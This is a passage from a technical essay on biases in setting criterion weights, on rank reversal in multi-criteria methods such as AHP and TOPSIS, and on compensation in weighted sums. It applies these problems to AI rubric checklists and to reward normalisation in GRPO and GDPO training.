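Two real appraisals show how biases in weighting can look in practice. In a wind farm appraisal, one participant gave a one-point difference in public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. In another appraisal, participants rated the importance of each criterion directly and gave economic criteria a low weight. The most expensive option then came first, which surprised two of them. The wind farm weights could be sincere, since few participants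 in such appraisals would have to pay the costs. The surprise in the second case is better evidence that participants gave weights they didn't mean.

People may also give too much weight to a proxy for what they care about. Marttunen and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment on pollution control by Fischer and others, in which participants overweighted the level of emissions compared with the illness it caused. To weight emissions correctly, they would have had to work out how much illness each reduction prevents, which most people can't do. Some items on AI checklists are also proxies. For example, citing a clinical guideline is a rough sign that an answer is accurate, and an expert could easily give the citation more weight than its link to accuracy justifies.

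The name of a criterion may also affect its weight. In 124 sets of weights from 31 appraisals, Marttunen and colleagues found that environmental objectives averaged 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. One possible reason is that protecting nature sounds more honourable than saving money. But many people invited to the appraisals had a particular concern for the environment, and the options in some appraisals may have differed little in cost, so the gap alone doesn't prove a bias.

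### Splitting a criterion

People often give a criterion more total weight when it is split into several narrower ones, a tendency known as the splitting bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, studied it in a real decision about regulating a Finnish lake and river system. Local residents and university students weighted the criteria in several arrangements, some more detailed than others, and the researchers tested whether instruction and training could remove the bias. Most of the students avoided it, but nearly all the residents showed it, and the total weight of a group of criteria grew in proportion to the number of items it contained.

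The students' success may be weak evidence about the effects of training. Marttunen and colleagues report that some students treated the task as a calculation exercise in minimising the bias. The residents are more like the people whose weights an environmental planner would collect.

Splitting an objective into parts doesn't affect everyone's weights in the same way. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, the average weight of an objective rose from about 0.5 to 0.64 when participants weighted its four parts separately, but one participant's weight rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. For some people, splitting lowered the weight.

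If people really express only rankings, both effects are easy to explain. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed that methods which calculate weights from ranks can produce a splitting bias even when a person's preferences are perfectly consistent. A common formula of this kind gives the criterion in place i, out of n, the weight

wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

Suppose someone's true weights are 0.55 for safety and 0.45 for cost. Safety ranks first, so the formula gives it 0.75 and cost 0.25. Splitting either criterion changes these weights, even though the person's preferences stay the same. If the analyst splits safety into parts worth 0.30 and 0.25, cost ranks first and gets 0.61, and the two parts of safety share the remaining 0.39. If the analyst instead splits cost into parts worth 0.25 and 0.20, safety still ranks first, but its weight falls to 0.61 and cost's total rises to 0.39.

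### A criterion's place in the hierarchy

Analysts usually arrange long lists of criteria in a hierarchy. People weight the main objectives against each other and the parts within each objective, and the analyst multiplies the two weights. If the environment has a weight of 0.6 and water quality gets half of that weight, water quality has an overall weight of 0.3.

Dividing an objective into more criteria can also lead people to give it too little weight. If seven criteria are equally important, with two under one objective and five under another, the objectives should have weights of 2/7 and 5/7, or about 0.29 and 0.71. Someone who overlooks the number of criteria and gives each objective 0.5 will give the two criteria under the first objective 0.25 each and the five under the second 0.10 each.

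Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias and looked for it in 23 appraisals with uneven hierarchies. In 71 per cent of 103 sets of weights, criteria in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two groups had roughly equal total weights, as in the example. In 17 of the 20 sets where the heaviest single criterion did not belong to the heaviest objective, it belonged to the smallest group. These results fit a bias, but they could also arise if analysts tend to divide less important matters more finely. Only an experiment that rearranges the same criteria can separate the two explanations.

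Several experiments have found that a criterion gets more weight when it stands higher in the hierarchy. The appraisals show a similar pattern for cost. Its weight averaged 0.15 when it was a main objective and 0.10 when it was part of another objective, though these figures come from different decisions.

Long lists also leave little weight for the most important criterion. The heaviest criterion had an average weight of 0.40 in hierarchies with up to five criteria at the lowest level, but only 0.18 in those with more than 15, where 71 per cent of the criteria had weights of 0.05 or less. This is partly because the weights have to add up to 1. But Marttunen and colleagues found three appraisals in which the five to eight lightest criteria together weighed as much as the heaviest one, so doing well on these minor criteria could cancel out a failure on the main one. Rating scales can also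 cap the largest weight. If no criterion can count more than nine times as much as another, as on the usual scale of the analytic hierarchy process, the largest possible weight is 0.75 with four criteria and 0.50 with ten.

### Do people make weights too equal?

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that several of these effects occur because people start by giving every item in a group the same weight, then adjust too little towards their real preferences. An objective therefore starts with a larger share of the total weight when it is divided into more items in a flat list, and a criterion starts with a larger share when it is moved to the top of a hierarchy. This explanation fitted the answers of electricity company employees who weighted environmental and economic criteria for expanding the power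 system, once in a flat list and once in a hierarchy.

Equalising bias is the tendency to make weights too equal. *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) lists it among the biases that can seriously distort an analysis and are hard to correct. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) tested for it with 146 university students choosing a form of public transport. The study compared five weighting methods, each with the criteria in a flat list and in a hierarchy. SMART, swing weighting and point allocation showed more of the bias than the other two methods, which compare criteria in pairs. Using a hierarchy reduced the bias in all five.

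Marttunen and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign of the bias in 96 sets of weights from real appraisals, each covering two to four main objectives. The lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5 per cent of the sets were close to equal. Even when the main objectives were economic, social and environmental, which some analysts recommend weighting equally, the lowest weight was more than three-quarters of the highest in only 5 of 55 sets.

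The two results are compatible, because Marttunen and colleagues tested whether people end up with nearly equal weights, whereas Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation predicts only that weights will be more equal than the person's real preferences. Someone whose considered weights ran from 0.05 to 0.70 might state weights from 0.15 to 0.43, which would look clearly unequal even though the smallest had tripled. Most of the appraisals also used hierarchies, which reduced the bias in the students' answers, and a third used the analytic hierarchy process, one of the two methods that showed less of it. People with a stake in a decision may also have firmer preferences than students choosing between hypothetical transport options. The appraisals are good evidence that people don't simply give everything the same weight, but they can't rule out the milder bias, because nobody recorded what the participants'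 weights should have been.

### Starting points

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or position one considers, for example by stopping an adjustment too soon. Because there are no true weights to compare answers against, Rezaei (2021), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, asked students to estimate quantities whose actual values he could check. With both SMART and swing weighting, students set the smaller weights too high and the larger ones too low, even though SMART starts from the least important criterion and swing weighting from the most important.

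Trade-off questions have a less obvious starting point. In the flat example, the person imagines the second flat at the worst rent, €1,500, and lowers the rent until she is satisfied. If she stops at €1,300 when she should have gone down to €1,200, the commute seems to be worth €200 of the €900 rent range instead of €300, and its weight relative to rent falls from 0.33 to 0.22. Stopping too early therefore gives more weight to the criterion that people adjust, in this case rent.

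Sun and colleagues tested this by having the same participants adjust their most important criterion in some questions and the other criteria in the rest. Adjusting the most important criterion gave average weights of 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14 for the most important, middle and least important criteria. Comparing every criterion with the least important one gave 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The average shifts were modest, but one participant's weight for the middle criterion differed by 0.66 between the two versions.

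Scores can have the same problem. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025), 320 people had to find the level halfway in value between the best and the worst. The analyst's first suggestion for this level changed the scoring scale and therefore the options' total scores.

### Item counts as hidden weights

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, along with residents, patients and company employees, so the results don't show whether clinicians or language models setting weights for an AI checklist have the same biases. But a checklist can produce the effect of splitting without any error of judgement. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted items and 15 of them concern completeness, then completeness accounts for 75 per cent of the points, even if nobody chose that figure.

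Suppose a rubric for the chest-pain question has 15 items on completeness, three on accuracy and two on urgency. A thorough answer that fails both urgency items and passes everything else scores 18 out of 20, or 0.90. A short answer that sends the patient to hospital, makes no mistakes and covers five of the completeness items scores 0.50. If the developer had instead weighted whole criteria, at 0.3 for urgency, 0.3 for accuracy and 0.4 for completeness, the short answer would score higher, 0.73 to 0.70.

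Labels may not be enough to fix this. With the values that Gunjal and colleagues chose, a developer could mark the urgency items essential (1.0), the accuracy items important (0.7) and the completeness items optional (0.3). Urgency would still have only 23 per cent of the points and completeness 52 per cent, and the thorough answer would win by 0.77 to 0.65. To give urgency its intended 30 per cent and completeness its 40 per cent, each urgency item would have to count 5.6 times as much as a completeness item, but the largest ratio these labels allow is 3.3.

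As with the university rankings, a share of the points is not the same as influence on the order. But the number of items can vary for reasons unrelated to importance. A full account of chest pain could easily supply 15 facts to list as separate items, while the advice that the patient needs an ambulance is hard to divide that way. A model that writes its checklist from a long reference answer may well produce many items on completeness just because the reference contains many facts.

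### Tested remedies

The most direct remedy for range insensitivity is to show people the ranges. According to Marttunen and colleagues, experiments by von Nitzsch and Weber and by Fischer found that this reduces the bias. Pöyhönen found no clear difference when she added ranges to the questions used in the analytic hierarchy process, though she attributes this partly to the design of her experiment.

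Training has had mixed results. It may have helped the students in the lake study, but nearly all the residents still showed the splitting bias. Pöyhönen also reports that people who learned more about the method showed smaller biases, but her groups were small and she calls the result very preliminary.

Removing or balancing the starting point has worked better. In the 2025 experiment on scoring scales, Sun and colleagues reduced anchoring by leaving out the suggested level, and also by adding a second one on the opposite side. For trade-off questions, they combined comparisons against the most important criterion with comparisons against the least important one. The weights that best fitted both sets of answers were 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12. A compromise between two sets of answers will normally fall between them, so this result shows that the combined method depends less on either starting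 point, but not that its weights are closer to people's real preferences.

Grouping criteria can replace one bias with another. It made the students' weights less equal in the public transport experiment, but uneven groups can cause the asymmetry bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja therefore recommend a balanced structure. Marttunen and colleagues advise simplifying any list of more than 15 criteria and asking people to compare criteria from different groups as a check. They are experienced analysts, but their study of past appraisals didn't test this advice.

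Jacobi and Hobbs tried to correct the weights afterwards. They used each employee's two sets of weights to estimate how strongly the starting point had influenced the answers, and then removed that influence. In a simplified example, an employee's real weights are 0.4 for the environment and 0.6 for cost, and the list has four environmental items and one for cost. Equal weights would give the environment 0.8 in the flat list and 0.5 in the hierarchy. If she moves 60 per cent of the way from equal weights to her real preference, she states 0.56 in the flat list and 0.44 in the hierarchy. The starting points differ by 0.3 and her answers by 0.12, so the starting point has 40 per cent of the influence on her answers. Removing that influence from either answer gives her real environmental weight, 0.4.

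The correction assumes that people start from equal weights and stop adjusting equally early both times. Even without this assumption, the analyst could tell from the gap between 0.56 and 0.44 that the layout had affected the answers. Developers could run the same check on a rubric by asking clinicians to weight the broad criteria and, separately, the individual items, and then comparing the totals.

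## Rank reversal when the set of options changes

Suppose the model in the chest-pain example writes a third answer, C, which scores 20 on urgency and 0 on accuracy and completeness. Under some common scoring rules, adding C changes the choice between A and B, even though A and B are the same as before and nobody would choose C. Rank reversal occurs when two unchanged options switch order because a third has joined or left the set.

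On the original scales it can't happen. A scores 64, B scores 70 and C scores 6, and C's scores play no part in the other totals. But many analysts use min-max scaling, which gives the worst option in the set a 0 on each criterion and the best a 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

With the same weights as before (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4), the results are:

| Answer and set | Urgency | Accuracy | Completeness | Total |
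|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scaled over A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B, scaled over A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| A, scaled over A, B and C | 1 | 0.875 | 0.40 | 0.7225 |
| B, scaled over A, B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Adding C helps A by stretching two of the scales. B's 10-point lead on accuracy used to fill the whole scale and now fills an eighth of it. B's lead on completeness has shrunk from 1 to 0.6. C is no worse than B on urgency, so A's lead there is unchanged.

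This is the mistake of stretching a scale while keeping its weight, but here the scales stretched because the set of options changed, without anyone deciding to stretch them. If the weights were right for the first set, accuracy's weight should now be eight times as large and completeness's weight five-thirds as large. B would then lead by 0.4 again. A gate has the same problem, since with a pass mark of 0.65, A would fail in the first set and pass in the second.

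### Copies, scales and deleted criteria

Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, reviewed 130 articles on the subject. Most of the tests they found add or remove an option that ought to be irrelevant, such as one that is clearly worse than the others, like C, or a near copy of one of them. Some researchers instead replace a losing option with an even worse one and check whether the winner changes.

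The literature often also uses the term "rank reversal" for two related problems in which the set of options stays the same. In one, the analyst changes the numerical scale. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) gives an example from NASA's planning for a space station near the moon. Test subjects compared 20 features of the living quarters in pairs, and NASA's manual counted "more important" as 2 and a tie as 1. Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the priorities for six of the features. With the manual's numbers, trash removal ranked above a table for the crew, by 0.163 to 0.162. When they counted "more important" as 6, the table ranked higher, by 0.147 to 0.137, although the direction of every judgement stayed the same.

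In the other case, the analyst deletes a criterion on which all the options tie. Suppose there are two groups of criteria, each with a weight of 0.5. The first group contains two equally weighted criteria and the second contains one. Option P beats Q by 60 points on one criterion in the first group, ties with it on the other, and loses by 40 points in the second group, so Q leads overall by 5 points. If the analyst deletes the tied criterion, the other criterion in its group gets the full 0.5 weight, and P leads by 10. Developers could accidentally cause such a reversal by removing a checklist item that every answer now passes.

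### The copy that changed the winner

The longest dispute about rank reversal concerns the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People compare the options two at a time on each criterion and judge how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. The analyst uses these ratios to calculate each option's share of the criterion, and the shares add up to 1. People compare the criteria in the same way to produce weights. An option's total is the weighted sum of its shares.

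In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example with three options (A, B and C) and three equally weighted criteria. On the first criterion, B was nine times as good as A and C. On the second, A was nine times as good as B and C. On the third, A, B and C scored in the ratio 8 to 9 to 1. Belton and Gear then added D, a copy of B.

| Option | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion | Total |
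|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without D | 1/11 | 9/11 | 8/18 | 0.45 |
| B, without D | 9/11 | 1/11 | 9/18 | 0.47 |
| A, with D | 1/20 | 9/12 | 8/27 | 0.37 |
| B, with D | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.29 |

B ranked first until D, a copy of B, was added. Then A ranked first. The options share the points on each criterion. B and D are both strong on the first criterion, so B's share there falls from 0.82 to 0.45. A is strong on the second criterion, where D is weak, so A's share there falls only from 0.82 to 0.75.

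Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called the method's rankings "arbitrary". He objected to the assumption that people can weight the criteria without knowing the options. If the options' shares of each criterion always add up to 1, the worth of a given share depends on which options are being compared, so a weight that ignores them has no fixed meaning. As Aires and Ferreira explain, Dyer wanted analysts to normalise weights and scores over the same range of options. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) likewise proposes linking normalisation to the weights to avoid reversals.

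Belton and Gear's simpler remedy was to give the best option on each criterion a score of 1 instead of making the scores add up to 1. In their example, B then leads by 0.70 to 0.67, with or without the copy. But this works only if an added option doesn't set a new best score on any criterion and a removed option didn't hold one. Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas soon published a counterexample. Belton and Gear replied that Saaty and Vargas had misread the procedure, which required the weights to change along with the scores.

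Holder (1990), in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, found the same fault in a real appraisal. Analysts had helped British Airways choose between three computer systems, using the best-equals-1 version to avoid reversals. DB2 narrowly beat TPF, and ACP came last. When Holder removed ACP and rescaled the scores, assuming that the ratios between the other two stayed the same, TPF beat DB2 by 0.68 to 0.62. The order changed because ACP had been the best system on some criteria and so had set the scale for them. The effect is harder to produce with more options. In a ranking of 16 Israeli football teams by the original method, Holder had to add three identical imaginary teams to make the third and fourth teams swap places.

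### Saaty's defence

Saaty accepted the arithmetic but denied that every reversal is an error. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he retells an example in which a woman chooses between the only two hats in a small town's shop. She slightly prefers hat A until the assistant finds another just like it. She then buys hat B, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty gives style a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. Hat A scores 0.6 and hat B 0.4 at first, but after the copy turns up, A scores 0.24 and B 0.51. In another of his examples, a company values Jack above Susan because he has computer skills it badly needs. After it hires John, who has the same skills, Susan becomes more valuable than Jack.

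These reversals are reasonable, but in each case something about the options has changed. Hat A is no longer rare, and in Saaty's calculation the judgement on rareness changes from a tie to B being six times as good. A weighted sum with fixed scales would also reverse if rareness were a criterion and the analyst scored it again. In Belton and Gear's example, by contrast, B loses points on every criterion, whatever the criteria measure. If they measured a machine's speed, safety and running cost, adding a second identical machine to the catalogue would make the first look slower and more dangerous. *Pairwise Aggregated Hierarchical Analysis* similarly accepts reversals when the new option brings relevant information, but points out that the original AHP can reverse rankings without any, even if all the judgements are consistent.

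Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, object that a criterion for the number of copies would make each option's score depend on the others, which rival methods forbid. That is true, but the dependence would then be limited to one criterion that people can see and weight. They also recommend using the version of AHP with shares that add up to 1 when uniqueness matters. When it doesn't, they recommend fixing the ideal using the first set of options and letting later ones score above 1. This keeps the order because the scores are no longer rescaled when the set changes.

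Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, rejects Belton and Gear's evidence for another reason. People's judgements contain errors, so the totals are only estimates, and he argues that examples which treat them as exact prove nothing. This is a good reason to distrust B's original lead of 0.02, but it doesn't explain why adding a copy of B should move the estimates in A's favour.

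### Other methods and fixed bounds

AHP accounts for 99 of the 130 articles in Aires and Ferreira's review, but this count mostly reflects which methods researchers have studied. Mazurek and Calvo list reversals in ordinary weighted sums whose scaling depends on the set of options. They also list them in several other families of methods, including outranking methods, which compare options in pairs and can also produce cycles. Hamel and Kostner (2024), in *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, write that some type of reversal occurs in virtually every method.

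Hamel and Kostner's own method ranks an option by how many options it equals or beats under the weights least favourable to it. In one of their examples, an option's value rises from 1 to 6 when five options that it beats join the set, while its rival stays at 2. They consider this useful because it shows that the rival is unusual and hard to compare with the rest. That is a fair point for someone who wants to know how an option stands within a pool, but it doesn't help someone decide which of two answers is better for a patient.

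TOPSIS, another popular method, scores an option by its distance from an imaginary best option and an imaginary worst one. Analysts normally base both on the best and worst scores in the set, so adding an option can change them. One solution is to set the minimum and maximum for each criterion in advance. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) uses a version called R-TOPSIS, which requires these limits and calculates both the scaled scores and the imaginary options from them.

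Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, traces a reversal in a supplier-selection example to the normalisation step. Fixed normalisation bounds prevent reversals of this kind. If the bounds and weights are fixed and the formula uses only an option's own scores, its total doesn't depend on the other options, so adding or removing options can't reorder the rest. Fixed bounds don't help if the scores depend on the set. For example, a judge model that reads several answers side by side might give a mediocre answer a higher score when the others are terrible.

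### Two ways to normalise a reward

Sampled answers to a prompt are also a set of options, and it changes every time the model samples again. GRPO, the training algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used, compares the answers within each group. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them first. For answer i with rewards r₁ᵢ to rₙᵢ:

Rᵢ = Σₖ wₖrₖᵢ

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

The mean and standard deviation (sd) are calculated across the answers to that prompt. Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

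Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, that adding rewards together before normalizing them loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer earns both rewards instead, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Liu and colleagues think the second case should produce a larger update to the model.

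Like MO-GRPO, GDPO normalises each reward separately and adds afterwards:

zₖᵢ = (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / sd(rₖ)

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖzₖᵢ

It then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. In the example, an answer that earns both rewards now gets an advantage of 1.41 before this rescaling, and an answer that earns only one gets 0.71.

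Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) describe the loss more generally in *BalCapRLa*. GRPO computes an answer's advantage from the total of its rewards, so two answers with different strengths but equal totals get the same advantage. Normalising each reward separately can give them different advantages. But a weighted sum is meant to treat answers with equal totals as equally good. If the weights are correct exchange rates, ignoring how an answer reached its total loses nothing relevant. If they are rough guesses, as training weights often are, the extra distinctions may help, but they won't necessarily favour the better answer.

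Separate normalisation does not always preserve distinctions between answers either. Liu and colleagues mention three answers that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. GDPO's separate scores are not zero, but with equal weights they cancel out when added, so every advantage is again zero.

The experimental results mostly favour GDPO. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, rewarding both correct calls and the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and used the right format 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. Another possible fix, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, gave 29.3 per cent accuracy and no answers in the right format.

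In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers below a length limit. On problems from AIME, an American competition, a small DeepSeek model got 29.4 per cent right after training with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. It had managed 29.8 per cent before training, so GDPO nearly preserved its accuracy while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent. With two larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate on some of the other tests, though GDPO always produced fewer overlong answers. GDPO also raised the pass rate in programming by 1.1 to 3.3 points when there were two rewards. With three rewards the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs. (The programming runs, and some of those in mathematics, paid the length reward only for correct answers, which is a kind of gate.)

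Part of the gain in tool calling may come from unequal scales. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could affect their sum far more. The experiment didn't compare GDPO with dividing the correctness reward by six. Unequal scales can't explain the results in mathematics, where both rewards were 0 or 1. Ye and colleagues also found that normalising each reward separately beat GRPO in training models to describe images, with rewards for precision, coverage and good language. Developers can switch to this method with one setting in TRL, a widely used training library, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

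### The chest-pain answers in a training group

None of these papers works out what the two formulas do to the order of a particular pair of answers, but the calculation is simple. GRPO subtracts the same mean from every total in the group and divides by the same positive number. Two answers therefore always keep the order of their weighted totals, whatever else the model has written. Under GDPO, the lead of answer A over answer B is

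Σₖ wₖ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B)) / sd(rₖ)

One point on criterion k is now worth wₖ/sd(rₖ), and the standard deviation depends on the other answers in the group, so the exchange rates between criteria change from group to group. The final rescaling across the batch can't correct this because it treats every answer the same way.

The table uses the original scores and weights. The standard deviations are calculated by dividing by the number of answers. Some training software divides by one less than that, which changes the size of the leads but not their direction.

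| Answers in the group | Lead under GRPO | Lead under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | B by 2.0 | B by 0.8 |
| A, B, C | B by 0.21 | B by 0.03 |
| A, B, C, C | B by 0.20 | A by 0.027 |

Two copies of the useless answer C are enough to reverse the order under GDPO, and more copies strengthen the effect. In a group of 16 with 14 copies of C, A leads by 0.18. The order changes because only A scores well on urgency, so the copies of C make high urgency rarer and each point of it count for more.

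Here the reversal happens to favour the answer that could save the patient's life. With the alternative weights of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, A has the higher total, but GDPO puts B ahead by 0.6 in a group of just A and B, because it treats B's 10-point lead on accuracy as equal to A's 70-point lead on urgency.

Saaty's defence is weak in this setting. The patient will read only one answer, so the number of other answers the model drafted, and whether they resembled it, don't matter to him. A developer who wants varied answers, perhaps for a story-writing tool, could reward variety directly.

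Under GDPO, an answer that is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on one ranks higher in any group. The ranking can reverse only when each answer is better on some criterion, and those are the pairs that developers set weights to decide.

### The effect over many prompts

A single reversed pair hardly matters in a training run with many thousands of groups. If the standard deviations vary at random, answers like A will rank higher in some groups and answers like B in others, and much of the effect will average out.

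Systematic differences don't average out. If urgency scores have a standard deviation of 30 for chest pain and 2 for hay fever, a point of urgency counts 15 times as much for hay fever. Exchange rates also change as the model learns. For a pass-or-fail reward, the gap between passing and failing is 2 when half the answers pass, but 4.1 when 15 out of 16 do. That increase may be welcome when failing means a rare and dangerous mistake, but less so when it means a missing heading.

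When every answer in a group gets the same score on a criterion, that criterion has no effect in that group. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that under idealised conditions, the overall strength of a reward's signal in GDPO is proportional to the share of groups in which the reward varies. A safety reward that varies in 5 per cent of groups would have a tenth the strength of a style reward that varies in 50 per cent. The paper proposes weights that compensate for this. Correlated rewards cause another imbalance, much as teaching and administration did in the dean's ranking. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that positively correlated rewards raise each other's covariance with the combined advantage, so together they have more influence than their weights suggest.

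It is unclear how often GDPO reverses pairs in real training. The experiments measured accuracy, format, length and bugs separately, and did not specify how much accuracy a shorter answer was worth. They show that GDPO often improves several measures at once, but not whether it preserves a chosen trade-off between them. Improving several measures may be enough when developers only want a reasonable balance. But if a weight expresses a considered judgement about safety, a rule that changes the weight's meaning from prompt to prompt is harder to justify.

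### What fixed scales would cost

Developers could divide each reward by a constant chosen in advance instead of by the group's standard deviation, add the results, and let GRPO normalise the total. This would correct for differences in units, and the order of any two answers would not depend on the other answers in the group.

The constants are hard to choose. Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, discuss the same problem in ordinary appraisals, where analysts often don't know the full range of a criterion. If an option later falls outside the bounds, they have to discard it or move the bounds, and moving them can bring reversals back. Very wide bounds squeeze the differences that matter into a small part of the scale. In the paper's example, a grading scale runs from 0 to 100, but the actual grades lie between 15 and 40, and 35 already counts as high. Costa and colleagues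 suggest capping scores at the level the decision maker wants, which stops extreme scores from distorting the scale but also removes any credit for going beyond that level.

In training, the range of scores shifts because the model improves. Bounds based on its early answers may soon be too narrow, and if scores are capped there, further progress earns no extra reward. Bounds wide enough for the best imaginable answer could make early improvements count for too little beside a reward that varies more. GDPO avoids both problems by adjusting the scale automatically.

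Another method, GOPO, avoids choosing bounds by using only the answers' ranks within the group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that its designers trust a reward model to order answers but not to measure the distance between them. Given fixed weighted totals, GOPO would never rank answer A above answer B if B had the higher total. But it would treat a narrow win and a huge one alike, and it would still need a way to calculate the totals before ranking the answers.

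A developer could also estimate each reward's spread from a large sample of answers to many prompts, and update the estimate only occasionally. Each update would change the exchange rates for all prompts at once and at a known time, so people could check whether the new rates still matched what they wanted.

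## What a high total can hide

Fixed scales keep two answers in the same order whatever else the model writes, but they don't stop a good total from hiding a serious failure. Answer B in the chest-pain example gets 70 points with only 20 for urgency, because in a weighted sum every criterion can make up for every other. Munda (2008), in *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation for a Sustainable Economy*, illustrates this offsetting, called compensation, with a school report. Compensation is full if the school adds up the marks, so that a student with 2 out of 10 in mathematics can still pass thanks to a 10 in literature. It is partial if the school limits the offsetting, for example by letting literature make up for a 4 in mathematics but not for a 2.

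A lexicographic rule allows no compensation. It orders options the way a dictionary orders words, ranking them by the most important criterion and using the next one only to break ties. Munda's example is a shopper who narrows down ten jackets by price, then how they look on him, then colour and finally fabric. If only one jacket had an acceptable price, he would buy it however badly it fitted. Analysts sometimes call the first criterion the "dictator".

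Munda also shows how much full compensation can hide. He scaled nine indicators from 0 to 100 across four cities and added them up with equal weights. Moscow came first with 533 points, followed by Budapest with 513, New York with 492 and Amsterdam with 463. Yet Moscow had the longest journeys to work, the most crowded housing and less than a fifth of Amsterdam's economic output per person. Moscow got 100 points for its theft rate and Amsterdam got none, but Munda finds Moscow's recorded rate suspiciously low and Amsterdam's suspiciously high. The totals don't show that removing this one doubtful indicator would move Amsterdam from last place to first, with 463 points to Moscow's 433.

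### Good scores for useless treatments

Compensation is often reasonable. A drug that is much more effective than its rival but slightly less convenient should rank higher. In *Treacle and smallpox*, Morton objects to compensation only where the value of some criteria depends on others.

A weighted sum assumes preferential independence, so ten points on one criterion add the same amount to the total whatever the option scores elsewhere. The argument combines this with the premise that a treatment is worthless if it improves nobody's health, even if it is easy to take, backed by careful studies and meant for the dying. A weighted sum therefore gives a useless treatment points for qualities that are worth nothing in its case, and with enough of these points it can beat a treatment that works.

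Morton turns this into two tests. A model passes the treacle test, named after a popular 17th-century remedy for bubonic plague called Venice treacle, if a completely ineffective treatment can never outscore one that does patients some good. It passes the smallpox test if a treatment for a disease that nobody has can never outscore one for a disease that some people do have. Models with a separate criterion for severity are likely to fail the smallpox test. Suppose severity has a weight of w, smallpox scores s on it and a milder disease that still exists scores t. Smallpox vaccination then gets w(s − t) more points for severity than a treatment for the milder disease, and it ranks higher overall unless the other treatment makes up the difference on the remaining criteria.

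Morton tried the tests on a published model from *Developing a prioritisation framework in an English Primary Care Trust* (Wilson, Rees and Fordham, 2006). In a workshop, about 20 clinicians, managers and others weighted seven criteria and scored four invented proposals from 0 to 10. Option Y, a screening programme, came first with a total of 7.87, and Option Z, a mental health programme, came last with 3.05. Y had scored 9 on need, which had a weight of 0.198, so setting its need to zero lowers its total to 6.09. Y had also scored 7 on effectiveness, which had a weight of 0.15, and setting that to zero as well lowers the total to 5.04. Y would therefore still beat Z by about two points even if the programme were ineffective and nobody had the disease.

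This comparison is weaker than it looks because Morton presents Z as a treatment that offers some benefit, whereas the workshop participants thought it would make both effectiveness and quality of life worse. They scored it 1.3 and 2.3 on these criteria, on a scale where 5 means no change from existing services.

But the model fails the tests even with fairer examples. A proposal that improves effectiveness and quality of life by one point each and leaves everything else at 5 gets a total of 5.33. A useless proposal for a disease that nobody has gets 0 for need, 5 for effectiveness, quality of life and prevention, and 10 for access, official priorities and ease of delivery. Its total is 5.58, so it ranks above the proposal that helps patients.

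Wilson and colleagues ranked proposals by cost per point, dividing each proposal's cost by its total and putting the lowest first. This doesn't solve the problem. The screening programme was expected to save £7.78 million, so its cost per point was about −£0.99 million. Reducing its total to 5.04 changes that figure to −£1.54 million, which makes the useless version look like even better value. The protection came from the health trust's board, which could change the order if it justified and documented the change.

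Marsh and colleagues found a similar fault in the German application of EVIDEM. Efficacy had a weight of only 0.086, so a placebo with the maximum score on each of the other 13 criteria would total 0.914 out of 1. They acknowledge that a real placebo might score lower, because its lack of effect could also reduce its scores for patient-reported outcomes, public health and clinical guidelines.

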